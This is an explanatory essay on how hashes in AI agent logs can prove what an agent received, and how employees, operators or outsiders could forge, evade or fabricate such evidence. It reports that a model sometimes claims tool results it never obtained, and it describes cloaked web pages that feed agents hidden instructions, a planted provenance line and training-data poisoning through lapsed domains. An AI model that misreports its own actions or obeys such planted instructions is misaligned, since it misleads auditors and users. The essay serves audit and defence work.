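# Content fingerprints as evidence of what an AI system saw, and how they hold up against adversaries

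## What a fingerprint of an AI system's input is meant to prove

A content fingerprint is a short value that a program computes from a piece of content, such as a photograph, a web page or a sound recording, so that the content can be identified later. Software uses fingerprints to find duplicate files, check downloads and recognise known illegal images. More recently, they have become common in the logs of AI agents. An agent is a program built around an AI model that works through a task in many steps, reading content and calling tools such as a browser or a payment system. People consult an agent's log to find out why it did something. Often the log holds a fingerprint of each item the agent received but no copy of the item.

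Suppose an employee photographs a restaurant receipt and uploads the photograph to the firm's expenses agent. The agent reads the total as 480 dollars and pays it, and the firm bills the dinner to a client. The log keeps the time, the employee's account, the amount and a fingerprint of the photograph, but the firm deletes the photograph a few weeks later. Months afterwards, the client disputes the bill and says the receipt was for 48 dollars. The employee may have doctored the receipt, the model may have misread 48 as 480, or the client may be wrong. The log entry alone can't settle this, because nobody can read the total from a fingerprint. Someone has to produce a photograph, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the log. What the comparison proves depends on the kind of fingerprint and on who could have tampered with the photograph or the logged fingerprint.

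### Why operators keep the fingerprint and not the content

The most obvious reason to log a fingerprint instead of the full content is size. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a log entry for every movement of content into or out of an agent's working context. At 512 bytes per entry, a run with a thousand such movements produces about half a megabyte of records, while full screenshots of the same run take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes.

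For images, though, Shah and Kathrotia think keeping only the fingerprint has a drawback. If an agent's log refers to the output of a command, the operator can often run the command again, but no one can retake a screenshot of a page that has since changed. An audit therefore needs the archived original, and they suggest cropping, storing only the differences between frames, or blacking out personal details to reduce the burden of keeping it. The receipt is a slightly better case because the employee may still have the photograph on a phone, but then the only surviving original is held by someone with an interest in the audit's outcome.

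Privacy, like cost, is a reason to keep content out of the log. A receipt shows a place, a time and perhaps a name and part of a card number, and most of what an agent reads is at least as revealing. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a shared screen, logs the software's decisions but not the raw screen text or speech. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logger that by default puts only hashes and structural metadata in the permanent log and keeps the content, encrypted, in a separate store. If the operator loses that store and has no other copy, the log still proves that a record existed, but nobody can recover its content.

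Organisations must also delete personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has run out. Many agent logs are hash chains, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so that later changes can be detected. Deleting one entry breaks the chain. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, has written guidelines for blockchains, which have the same problem. It prefers that the permanent record hold only a proof of existence, such as a hash computed with a secret key or a salt (a long random value mixed in before hashing), and that the data be stored elsewhere (EDPB, 2026).

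The salt matters because some content is easy to guess. Anyone can hash every plausible total from 1 to 10,000 dollars and see which one matches a logged hash of the amount. A secret salt prevents this. Once the operator deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, which serves erasure but also ends the fingerprint's use as evidence. Even then, the EDPB treats the hash as personal data. Bindschaedler and colleagues destroy encryption keys to achieve erasure, but they present this as an operational mechanism and say that whether it satisfies the GDPR depends on the circumstances.

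*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces so that authorised parties can reconstruct what an agent did. A fingerprint only partly serves this purpose, because someone can use it to check a candidate input but can't reconstruct the input from it.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

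The main legal duty to keep such logs in Europe is Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes its requirement that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The full text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, lists three purposes for recording these events: spotting when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and letting the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

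Nothing there mentions fingerprints or requires the log to reveal tampering. Only paragraph 3 requires logging input data, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs of such systems must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. On a plain reading, "input data" means the data itself, so it is doubtful that logging only a fingerprint would meet the requirement.

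The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Under it, Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates (Annex I). A system already on the market before its date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

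Zhao points out that whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. An agent that only reimburses receipts probably isn't high-risk, so the firm in the example can mostly decide for itself what to log.

### Hashes, distances and matches

Agent logs use two families of fingerprint, which behave in nearly opposite ways. The receipt serves to illustrate the terms.

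| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptographic hash | A function such as SHA-256 whose output changes completely when any bit of the input changes | Re-saving the photograph gives an unrelated fingerprint, though the picture looks the same |
| Perceptual hash | A function that gives equal or close outputs for media that look or sound alike | The re-saved photograph has the same fingerprint, or one a few bits away |
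| Hamming distance | The number of positions at which two equally long strings of bits differ | 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2 |
| Match threshold | The largest distance between two perceptual fingerprints that still counts as a match | At a threshold of 8, two photographs at distance 5 match and two at distance 12 do not |
| Preimage | An input that produces a given fingerprint | Someone who has only the log entry constructs a file that hashes to it |
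| Second preimage | A different input with the same fingerprint as a given input | Someone who has the 480-dollar photograph constructs a 48-dollar one with the same fingerprint |
| Collision | Any two different inputs with the same fingerprint | Someone prepares a 480-dollar and a 48-dollar photograph together so that their fingerprints agree |

The last three rows differ in how much freedom the attacker has. For an ideal cryptographic hash with *n* bits of output, finding a preimage or a second preimage takes about 2^*n* attempts. Finding a collision takes only about 2^(*n*/2), because a match between any two of the inputs tried counts. For SHA-256, that means roughly 2^256 and 2^128 attempts, both infeasible. When a hash function weakens, collisions usually become feasible first, and they are useful only to someone who helped make both files.

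Perceptual hashes offer no comparable guarantee. They are designed to give many different files the same fingerprint, and unrelated files sometimes share one too. *MONET* (2026), which documents a large dataset of captioned images, describes using a 64-bit perceptual hash to help remove about 21.6 million duplicates. Allowing a greater distance between hashes began to mix real duplicates with unrelated pictures of similar layout, and the hashes of some unrelated pictures differed by only one bit.

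When two different items match although nobody manipulated either, the match is accidental. When someone causes the match deliberately, it is forged. The opposite attack, evasion, changes content so that its fingerprint no longer matches the original's, although the content still looks or sounds the same. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a study of ways to establish where media come from, lists both attacks as weaknesses of perceptual hashing. It adds that an attacker can alter content after its fingerprint has entered a reference list, or prepare content beforehand so that the fingerprint added to the list collides with that of another, targeted item. This point about timing also applies to agent logs.

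### Four claims that a record might support

The sentence "the log proves what the agent saw" is too vague to test. Zhao argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only once it specifies the policy at issue, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding. The records may then support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. When applied to the receipt, the vague sentence contains four separate claims of very different strength.

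*These exact bytes arrived.* Suppose the employee still has the original file and its SHA-256 hash equals the one in the log. If the log entry is accurate, this is the file the logging software hashed, and the client can read the total for himself. A mismatch is much less informative, because a messaging app may have recompressed the photograph on its way to the client, and one changed bit is enough to make the hashes differ. A match also doesn't show that the receipt is genuine, since a forged receipt has a hash like any other file.

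When the surviving copy of a picture has been through a phone, an email and a PDF, people usually want to show that some version of the picture reached the AI system. This calls for a perceptual hash, which tolerates differences between copies, but that tolerance also makes a match vague. For example, in a photograph of a whole receipt, 48 and 480 differ by one small character. A dispute about the amount would depend entirely on that character, and whether a perceptual hash would register it is unknown until someone measures it.

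A fingerprint may be meant to prove that the model processed a particular input and nothing else. But an upload reaches the model through the harness, which is Shah and Kathrotia's term for all the code that runs between one model call and the next. The harness may shrink the photograph until the total is barely legible, and it places the image in a prompt with instructions, earlier messages and retrieved text. A fingerprint taken on arrival covers none of that. If the model read the total as 480 because of a sentence elsewhere in its prompt, the photograph's fingerprint will still match, but it won't explain why the model read that number.

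*Nothing was left out.* Suppose the employee noticed a mistake and sent a second photograph an hour later, but the log has no entry for it. Every fingerprint in the log is still correct. Zhao proves that if two histories, one with the omitted event and one without, leave identical records, then no sound rule that reads only those records can tell them apart, so the correct verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains do not help, because they protect only the entries that exist. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of their recorder. Evidence that nothing was left out has to come from a record that someone else writes, such as the upload server's log.

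### Who might deceive, and for what

Most work on agent security assumes that the adversary is whoever supplies the content. In the example, this is the employee, who chooses the file but cannot alter the log directly. With a forged match, he could submit a photograph showing 480 dollars, collect the money, and later produce one showing 48 with the same fingerprint, so that his fraud looks like the model's misreading. He only needs a collision, because he makes both files. A more ordinary fraud uses evasion. If the firm rejects receipts whose fingerprints it has seen before, he can submit a slightly changed copy and get paid twice. If the fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, re-saving the photograph is enough to evade the check. Getting a false entry into the log is harder, but he can try to mislead the software that writes the entries. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which one planted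 line, disguised as information about where content came from, defeated a naive check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. An entry that credits his receipt to a trusted source would spare it later scrutiny.

The operator who keeps the log can defeat the fingerprint most easily. If the model misread 48 as 480 and the firm wants to hide the error, someone who can write to the log can fabricate a 480-dollar receipt, put its hash into the entry, and recompute the later links if the log is chained. This false entry works however strong the hash function is, because it doesn't require breaking the hash. Shah and Kathrotia place an operator who can rewrite the log outside the scope of their design. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an operator may have a motive to rewrite history, so their recorder regularly publishes a digest of the log where the operator cannot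 change it.

Once such a digest is published, the firm can no longer swap the entry. It would have to find a different photograph with the same fingerprint, which for SHA-256 means finding a preimage or a second preimage. The firm could also use evasion, but only before the digest is published. If it hashes a slightly altered copy when the photograph arrives, the client's true copy will never match, and the question of what the system saw can't be decided.

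An outsider who disputes the record controls neither the upload nor the log. The client gains if he can show a 48-dollar receipt whose fingerprint matches the entry, since the firm's own log then appears to support his claim of an overcharge. He would need a second preimage to match a cryptographic hash, but to match a perceptual hash he needs only a picture within the match threshold, and the genuine photograph with a single digit edited may already be close. He can also evade a match with little effort by re-saving the real receipt, then argue that the log is unreliable because the copy's SHA-256 hash differs from the logged one. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence until someone has ruled out ordinary recompression. To plant a false entry, he would have to break into the store or have help inside the firm, but even one proven fake would let him cast doubt on all the other entries, including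 those that go against him.

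## Cryptographic hashes and the agent logs built on them

If a log holds a cryptographic hash of the receipt photograph, the dispute over 48 or 480 dollars depends on whether anyone could have made a second photograph with the same hash. Published designs for agent logs mostly use SHA-256, which NIST, the US standards agency, introduced in 2001. SHA-256 pads the file, cuts it into blocks of 512 bits and mixes each block into a running value in 64 steps. The value left after the last block is the hash, which is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file and is usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

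### What SHA-256 guarantees

Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is secure. People trust it because cryptographers have tried for 25 years to find an attack faster than trial and error and, as far as the public record shows, have failed. Its protection therefore rests on how much computation a deceiver would need to find a match by guessing.

The client has to match the hash already in the log, which would take about 2^256 guesses. The employee makes both photographs, so he would need only about 2^128 versions of each. Those versions form about 2^256 possible pairs, and about one pair should have matching hashes.

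Both tasks are infeasible. The world's bitcoin miners together computed roughly 10^21 SHA-256 hashes per second in 2025. At that rate, the employee would need more than 10 billion years and the client more than 10^48 years.

### How MD5 and SHA-1 failed

MD5, published in 1992, produces a 128-bit hash. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a flaw in its design and published collisions, and an ordinary computer can now produce one in seconds. Even without the flaw, MD5 would be too short for use today, because finding a collision in a perfect 128-bit function takes only about 2^64 attempts.

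The early MD5 collisions were pairs of nearly identical files, which limited their use for fraud. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger removed that limit with a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and then adds data that makes the hashes match. A year later, Stevens and other researchers used the technique to obtain a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. The spying program Flame, discovered in 2012, carried a forged Microsoft signature that also depended on an MD5 collision.

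SHA-1, which produces 160 bits, was also broken, but more slowly. Wang and colleagues described a theoretical attack in 2005. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, published two PDF files that look different but have the same SHA-1 hash. The computation took about 2^63 SHA-1 evaluations, about 100,000 times fewer than trial and error would need, but it still used 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-card time. As an example of possible fraud, the team described a pair of rental agreements with different rents, which is very similar to the case of the two receipts.

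Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in 2020. They spent about $75,000 renting 900 graphics cards for two months and made two encryption keys in different people's names. A signature on one key was also valid on the other.

The official retirement of SHA-1 has been slow. NIST ruled it out for creating digital signatures after 2013, and browser makers stopped accepting it in website certificates in 2017. In December 2022, NIST told US agencies to stop using it for every purpose by the end of 2030. An organisation may therefore still run software that writes SHA-1 fingerprints, and older archives contain many of them.

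Those old fingerprints still have value as evidence, because no one has published a practical second-preimage attack on either function. The best published preimage attack on MD5, from 2009, needs about 2^123 attempts, compared with 2^128 for brute force. If an MD5 log entry refers to a photograph that a disinterested person took, nobody can feasibly make a different file that matches the entry. If the employee supplied the photograph, the same entry is poor evidence against him, since he could have made two photographs with the same hash beforehand. The value of a weakened hash thus depends on who made the file and whether collisions were feasible at the time.

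### SHA-2 and SHA-3 at the end of 2026

SHA-256 and the longer SHA-512 belong to the SHA-2 family. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, notes that NIST continues to approve both. The published attacks on SHA-256 work only on shortened versions. In 2024, Yingxin Li and colleagues produced a practical collision for a version with 31 of the 64 steps. Brömme uses SHA-512 in his design for records that must last a long time, but he calls this a conservative choice and does not suggest that SHA-256 is unsuitable.

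SHA-3, standardised in 2015, has a different internal structure from SHA-2, so a flaw in SHA-2 would not automatically affect it. NIST still maintains SHA-3 and has released a draft revision of the specification for functions derived from it.

Several announcements in November and December 2026 raised doubts about cryptography in general. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's results concern lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic said that the results do not affect today's systems in practice but lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards, the algorithms it chose to resist quantum attack. The hash functions SHA-2 and SHA-3 do not use lattices.

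On 2 December three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), issued a separate warning that is harder to assess. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but they did not name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises the government for withholding the names. The experts Geller (2026) consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA also told operators of classified systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin point out that the agency does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken them. Their account does not mention hash functions. These reports neither connect the undisclosed discoveries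 with SHA-2 or SHA-3 nor rule out a connection.

The signatures on agent logs face a more definite deadline. The log formats below sign entries with ECDSA or Ed25519, and someone with a large quantum computer could forge both kinds of signature. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing such signatures and the methods computers use to agree on encryption keys. Under an executive order of June 2026, US agencies must move the signatures on their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2031. An expenses log that must still serve as evidence in the 2040s would need new signatures or timestamps before the old ones can no longer be trusted.

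### One log entry for the receipt

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs built on SHA-256. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Nobody is obliged to follow the proposal, and its details may change. The IETF's website listed the first version, of March 2026, as an individual's document outside any of its publication streams. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months at most, and the second version, of August 2026, expires in February 2027.

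If the expenses agent logged its approval of the 480-dollar payment in this format, the entry's main fields would hold the following.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| timestamp, agent_id, session_id | The time, the agent, and the run to which the entry belongs |
| action_type, action_detail | A decision to approve the payment |
| cost_estimate | 480 US dollars |
| record_phase | "pre_execution", meaning that the software wrote the entry before it paid |
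| input_hash | SHA-256 of the photograph |
| content_fingerprint | SHA-256 of the photograph, the model's output and its reasoning, taken together |
| prev_hash | SHA-256 of the whole previous entry |
| external_timestamp | Evidence of the time from an outside service |
| signature | A digital signature over the rest of the entry |

The software has to serialise an entry, or write it out as one sequence of bytes, before hashing it. The entry is in JSON, a text format that allows the same data to be written in many ways. The fields can come in any order, with or without spaces between them, and the amount can be 480 or 480.0. Each version has a different hash. Sharif therefore requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a set of rules that allows only one version. Brömme warns that without such rules, two systems may hash different bytes for what both treat as the same event. He adds that screenshots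 and other material that isn't JSON need equally exact rules.

The draft has no such rules for the photograph. It defines input_hash as the hash of "the input provided to the agent for this action". One programmer might take this to mean only the uploaded file, while another might include the employee's message and the agent's instructions. Both would be following the draft, but an auditor who had only the photograph could check the first programmer's log and not the second's.

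The software computes the broader content_fingerprint field over the full content of the action, including any input, output and reasoning, before it redacts anything. If the firm later blacks out a card number, the value still refers to the unredacted content. But to check it, an auditor needs every part of the original content. The employee can keep his photograph, but he probably never had the model's reasoning, so he can't use this value. The narrower input_hash is better evidence in a dispute about what the agent received.

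Both fields are optional, and none of the twelve mandatory fields would identify the photograph in an entry of this kind. The draft's privacy rules forbid raw input in the log and call for input_hash instead, but anyone who relies on such a log should still check that the software fills in that field.

Next, the software links the entry to the rest of the log by serialising and hashing the whole previous entry, including its signature, and storing the result as prev_hash. If someone later changes 480 to 48 without also rewriting all the later entries, the altered entry no longer matches the hash in the next one, and software that checks the log must report tampering.

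To sign the entry, the software serialises everything except the signature field, hashes the result and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the corresponding public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this entry. An outsider who breaks into the database can't add an entry that passes this check without the private key. But the firm may well hold that key itself, and then the signature doesn't protect the client against a false entry by the firm.

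A timestamp from outside the firm gives the client stronger evidence. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the software sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. If the statement dates from the day of the payment, the firm can't have invented the entry after the client complained. Brömme says that such evidence in general gives the latest time at which the record can have come into existence, and that the event itself may have happened earlier. By Sharif's figures, the request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, while serialising, hashing and signing together take about 2 milliseconds.

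The draft doesn't specify which bytes the authority should stamp. The timestamp is a field of the entry, and the signature covers every field except itself, so adding the timestamp after signing makes the signature fail verification. The software must either get the timestamp before signing or wait until the run ends and have the authority stamp the hash of the whole session, which is in the last entry.

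Erasure causes a more serious problem. When a person exercises the right to have data deleted, the firm replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that says when and why it deleted the original. The tombstone has a different hash, so the chain would appear broken at that point. Sharif's solution is to store the original entry's hash in the tombstone and let checking software accept the break. The tombstone should also keep the content_fingerprint, so someone can still prove that particular content existed.

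However, nothing in the chain protects that copied value. The old hash covers the original entry, which no longer exists, so nobody can use it to check whether the firm copied the fingerprint correctly, and the original signature no longer verifies either. If the employee asked for erasure, the firm could write a false fingerprint into the tombstone, and the checks in the draft would not reveal it. The firm would need to sign and timestamp the tombstone as a new record at the time of deletion, or leave a copy of the original entry with someone else.

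### What other log formats protect

An entry can contain a hash of the photograph that the log's own security measures don't protect. For example, the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard (*AIVS*; Stone, 2026), another Internet-Draft, describes a package with a hash-chained log, an optional signature and a small program that checks them. For each row of the log, the software hashes the row number, session, type of action, tool, cost of the action, time and previous hash, but not the recorded inputs and outputs.

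Stone does this on purpose, so that operators can shorten long outputs and redact sensitive inputs without breaking the chain. As a result, the firm could change the receipt's total in the recorded output from 480 to 48, or replace a stored hash of the photograph, and the log would still pass the check. In the draft's example, the checking program reports that the session proof is "intact and unmodified", which is true of the sequence of actions but not of what the agent read. Stone concedes in the draft's security section that a malicious agent could fabricate the inputs and outputs from the start, but the list of what AIVS does not prove omits the simpler possibility that someone changes them later.

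The same draft contains a much smaller format, AIVS-Micro, which records one visit to one web page in 200 bytes. Its signature covers the address, the time and a SHA-256 hash of the page's content. This record is stronger evidence of what an agent saw than the full package is.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) addresses a different source of deception, the model itself, which sometimes reports the result of a tool call it never made. In Basu's system, the software that runs the tools issues a signed record of each call, with hashes of its input and output, a count of the results and a few extracted facts, such as a total. The system then compares the model's answer with these records. On 1,800 artificial cases, it detected 91% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers.

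Such a record would expose the discrepancy if a text-recognition tool read 48 from the photograph and the model reported 480, but if the tool itself misread the photograph, the record would contain the same mistake. The paper is also inconsistent about what the signature covers. Basu says changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula includes only the record's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. As printed, it protects neither the count nor the extracted total.

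These signatures use HMAC, in which the same secret key is used to sign records and to check them. The model cannot forge them because it never receives the key. But the client would need the firm's key to check a record, and with that key the client could also forge records.

The Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues comes closest to what the client needs. It chains its records, which hold hashes in place of content, and also groups them into batches of 100. For each batch it builds a Merkle tree by hashing the records in pairs, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, is left. To show that a record belongs to a batch, the firm has to disclose only that record and seven hashes from the tree. The software combines each root with the value for the previous batch and publishes the result on a blockchain.

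Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. With the Merkle trees, the software found all ten. Neither layer detected an operator who kept two complete versions of the log and showed a different one to each party, but the published values exposed this every time. Entries lack this protection until their batch is complete and published. The researchers estimate that publishing costs 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain.

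| Design | Is the hash of the content protected? | Outside evidence of time | Who can check an entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | Yes, if the software records it, until a tombstone replaces the entry | Optional timestamp | Anyone with the log and the public key |
| Stone's AIVS, full package | No | None | Anyone with the package |
| Basu's tool receipts | Yes | None | Only holders of the secret key |
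| Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder | Yes | Time of publication on the blockchain | Anyone with the record and its proof, plus the content if that is in dispute |

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) instead keeps the messages and tool results themselves in a signed record. The first version of this Internet-Draft expired in August 2026. For the EU AI Act's rule on recording the input data behind a biometric match, Birkholz and colleagues point to the stored message, whereas Sharif points to input_hash. With a full record, an auditor could look at the receipt, but the firm would have to store and protect everything the agent reads.

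### When an exact match is too strict

Innocent changes to a file also change its SHA-256 hash. If a messaging app has recompressed the client's copy of the photograph, the copy's hash won't match the one in the log. He can't tell from the hashes whether his copy is nearly identical to the logged one, because the hashes of two almost identical files are no closer than those of two random files.

Even without compression, an image file's hash changes if a program removes the location data and leaves every pixel the same. Hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file would avoid this problem, though not the effects of compression.

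Even an honest employee who has the original photograph on his phone may be unable to produce a file that matches the log entry. Some phones store photographs in one format and convert them to another during an upload. The firm's software then hashes the converted file, which the employee may not have. If he doesn't, and the firm has deleted its copy, no surviving file matches the entry, although nobody has done anything wrong. The firm could avoid this by giving him the exact file it hashed, along with the log entry, at the time of the upload.

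Once every exact copy of the photograph is gone, no one can reconstruct it from the hash. A 3-megabyte photograph has 24 million bits and its hash has only 256, so an average of 2^23,999,744 possible files of that size share each hash value. Even with unlimited computing power, someone who had only the log entry could not tell which one the employee had uploaded. If an exact copy turned up, they could still use the hash to confirm it.

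A log that holds only hashes is therefore most useful to whoever still has the file. If the employee cheated and the photograph would expose him, he can say he lost it, and the firm cannot use the log to prove otherwise.

Deletion also ties the firm to its choice of hash function. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) covers replacing cryptographic algorithms in running systems. If SHA-256 begins to weaken, a firm that still has the photographs can hash them again with SHA-3. A firm that has deleted them can only obtain a new timestamp, protected by stronger algorithms, for the old hashes, and must do so before collisions become practical. The timestamp would later show that the hashes existed before anyone could make colliding files. Sharif's format would also need changes, because the draft allows only SHA-256 and its hash fields don't include the function's name.

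### Hashes of guessable inputs

An unsalted hash reveals any content that someone can guess, as Sharif's example of a payment log illustrates. The hash of the input begins with 9f86d081, as does the SHA-256 hash of "test". The hash of the model's reasoning begins with 6b86b273, like that of "1", and the hash of one tool's parameters is that of an empty file. These are clearly placeholders, but many programmers would recognise them on sight, and the same hashes in a real log would reveal their contents just as easily.

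A photograph of a receipt is safe from this because nobody could guess the exact value of every pixel. The instruction to pay the employee is much easier to guess, since it might consist of an account number, a currency and an amount. If the amount is below 10,000 dollars, a colleague who knows the account and the form of the instruction has only a million amounts to try. Hashing them all takes ten seconds at the speed Sharif gives, 0.01 milliseconds per record, and preparing the guesses takes less than two minutes.

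Published documents are just as exposed. If an agent has read a known web page or a leaked memo, anyone with an identical copy of the file can hash it, search the log for that hash, and learn that the agent read the document. The operator may have wanted to keep that private.

The draft says that nobody can reverse the content_fingerprint to recover the data. This will often be true, because the value covers the model's reasoning, which is long and hard to guess. But the claim doesn't necessarily hold for the separate hashes of inputs, outputs and tool parameters. The draft recommends a random value called a nonce in entries at its higher trust levels, but the nonce is meant to detect repeated entries and provides no secrecy. It appears openly in the log, and the software does not mix it into the content hashes. The HMAC key in Basu's system doesn't help either, because the input and output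 hashes are ordinary SHA-256 values and the key is only used to sign them.

Mixing a secret salt into each content hash would prevent guessing, but it would also make the client dependent on the firm. He would need an entry's salt to test a photograph against it, and the firm could withhold the salt or say it no longer exists. The firm could instead give the employee the salt when he uploads the photograph. He could then prove a match without the firm's help, and the entry would remain unreadable to everyone else.

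## From the file received to the input the model processed

Suppose the employee still has the exact file he uploaded, and its SHA-256 hash matches the log entry. If the entry is genuine, the match establishes which file the firm received. But before the model processed the picture, software unpacked the file into pixels, probably shrank the picture, and turned the result into the numbers that a neural network takes as input. Any of these steps can change the picture, and the file's hash would not reveal the change.

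### The steps between the file and the model

| Step | What the software does | What a hash taken after this step identifies | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch | Accepts an upload or downloads a file | The exact bytes that arrived | What other people received from the same address, and what happened to the file next |
| Decode | Unpacks the compressed file into a grid of pixels | The picture, whatever metadata the file carried | Whether another program would get the same pixels from the same file |
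| Convert colour | Expresses each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue | The full-size picture as a screen would show it | How much detail survived shrinking |
| Resize or tile | Shrinks the picture and may cut it into squares | The picture at the size the model received | What the full-size picture looked like |
| Turn into numbers | Rescales the pixel values and arranges them for the network | The network's exact image input | The rest of the prompt, and how the model interpreted the picture |

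A hash taken late in this sequence is closer to what the model processed, but fewer people can check it. The client can hash a file on any computer. To reproduce a hash of the network's input, the client would need the same decoder, scaling method and number format, which model providers often keep private. Many firms also send their pictures to a model on the provider's servers, so they can hash what they send but cannot access the later steps.

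Shrinking can matter a great deal for a receipt. According to OpenAI's 2024 documentation for GPT-4o, the service shrank a detailed image to fit within 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, shrank it again until the shorter side was 768 pixels, and cut the result into squares of 512 pixels. A phone photograph of 3,024 by 4,032 pixels would reach the model at 768 by 1,024, with about one pixel for every 15 in the original. A digit 40 pixels high would end up 10 pixels high. Limits differ between models and change often, but an auditor who opens the original file on a large screen may well see a much sharper picture than the model had.

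The firm can reduce this uncertainty by shrinking the photograph to a size the provider accepts unchanged before sending it. It can then log hashes of both the original file and the smaller picture. If it keeps the smaller picture, the client can check whether the total was legible.

### The same address, different content

Uploads are the simple case, because the employee knows which photograph he sent. When an agent fetches a page or an image from the web, its log may hold only the address and a hash. The hash identifies what the agent's browser received, but someone else requesting the same address, even at the same moment, might have received something different.

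Most differences between downloaded copies have innocent causes. Websites vary their advertisements, language and prices from visitor to visitor, and many image hosts send one file format to browsers that support it and another to the rest. Two people can therefore download the same picture from the same address and get files with different SHA-256 hashes.

Some sites deliberately send different pages to different visitors. Search engines have long struggled with a form of this called cloaking, in which a site shows them one page and people another. In 2025 Shaked Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, described a version aimed at AI agents. The site identifies an agent by the traits of its browser and sends it a page with hidden instructions that human visitors don't receive. The attack worked in his tests against agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Later that year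 the security firm SPLX set up a website for an invented designer. Ordinary visitors saw a normal portfolio, but AI tools, including OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity, received a page of damaging claims about her, which they repeated.

If a site serves an AI system a different page from the one it serves ordinary browsers, an investigator who later opens the logged address in a browser will get a page that doesn't match the hash, and a correct log may look false. The site's owner can also deny having served anything else, and the AI system's operator can refute that only if it kept the page the system received.

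The content at a web address can also change over time. Several large collections of training images are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that some of these addresses belonged to domains whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy the domain and put up different images. They estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections.

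Their remedy was to publish a SHA-256 hash with each address, so that users could discard any picture that had changed. But they found that in an older collection, Conceptual Captions, more than half of the pictures still online no longer matched their original hashes. Most of the changed pictures they inspected had changed harmlessly, for example because the website had resized them. An exact hash therefore stops the substitution but also rejects many pictures that nobody has tampered with.

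### The same file, different pixels

Two computers may produce different pixels from the same file. Most video and most JPEG photographs store colour in a form loosely called YUV, with one value for brightness and two for colour. Screens and most AI models use RGB, the amounts of red, green and blue, so software has to convert YUV to RGB.

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) decoded twelve short video files on two computers, a Linux server with an x86 processor and an Apple laptop with an ARM processor. The decoded YUV frames were byte-identical for all twelve files. Both computers then converted the frames to RGB with the same version of the same library, and the results differed for every file. Neither computer could therefore have reproduced a SHA-256 hash of the other's RGB frames for any of the files.

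The researchers noticed the problem because the videos carried invisible watermarks, which a neural network reads back as a string of bits. In 2 of 13 files (12 videos and a still image), the bits read on the two computers differed, by at most 2 out of 256. To find the cause, the researchers saved the RGB frames from each computer and ran both sets through the network on both computers. When the two computers used the same frames, the network's raw scores differed by at most 0.00003. When one computer used the other's frames instead of its own, the scores changed by up to 0.92. The differences therefore came from the colour conversion, not the network.

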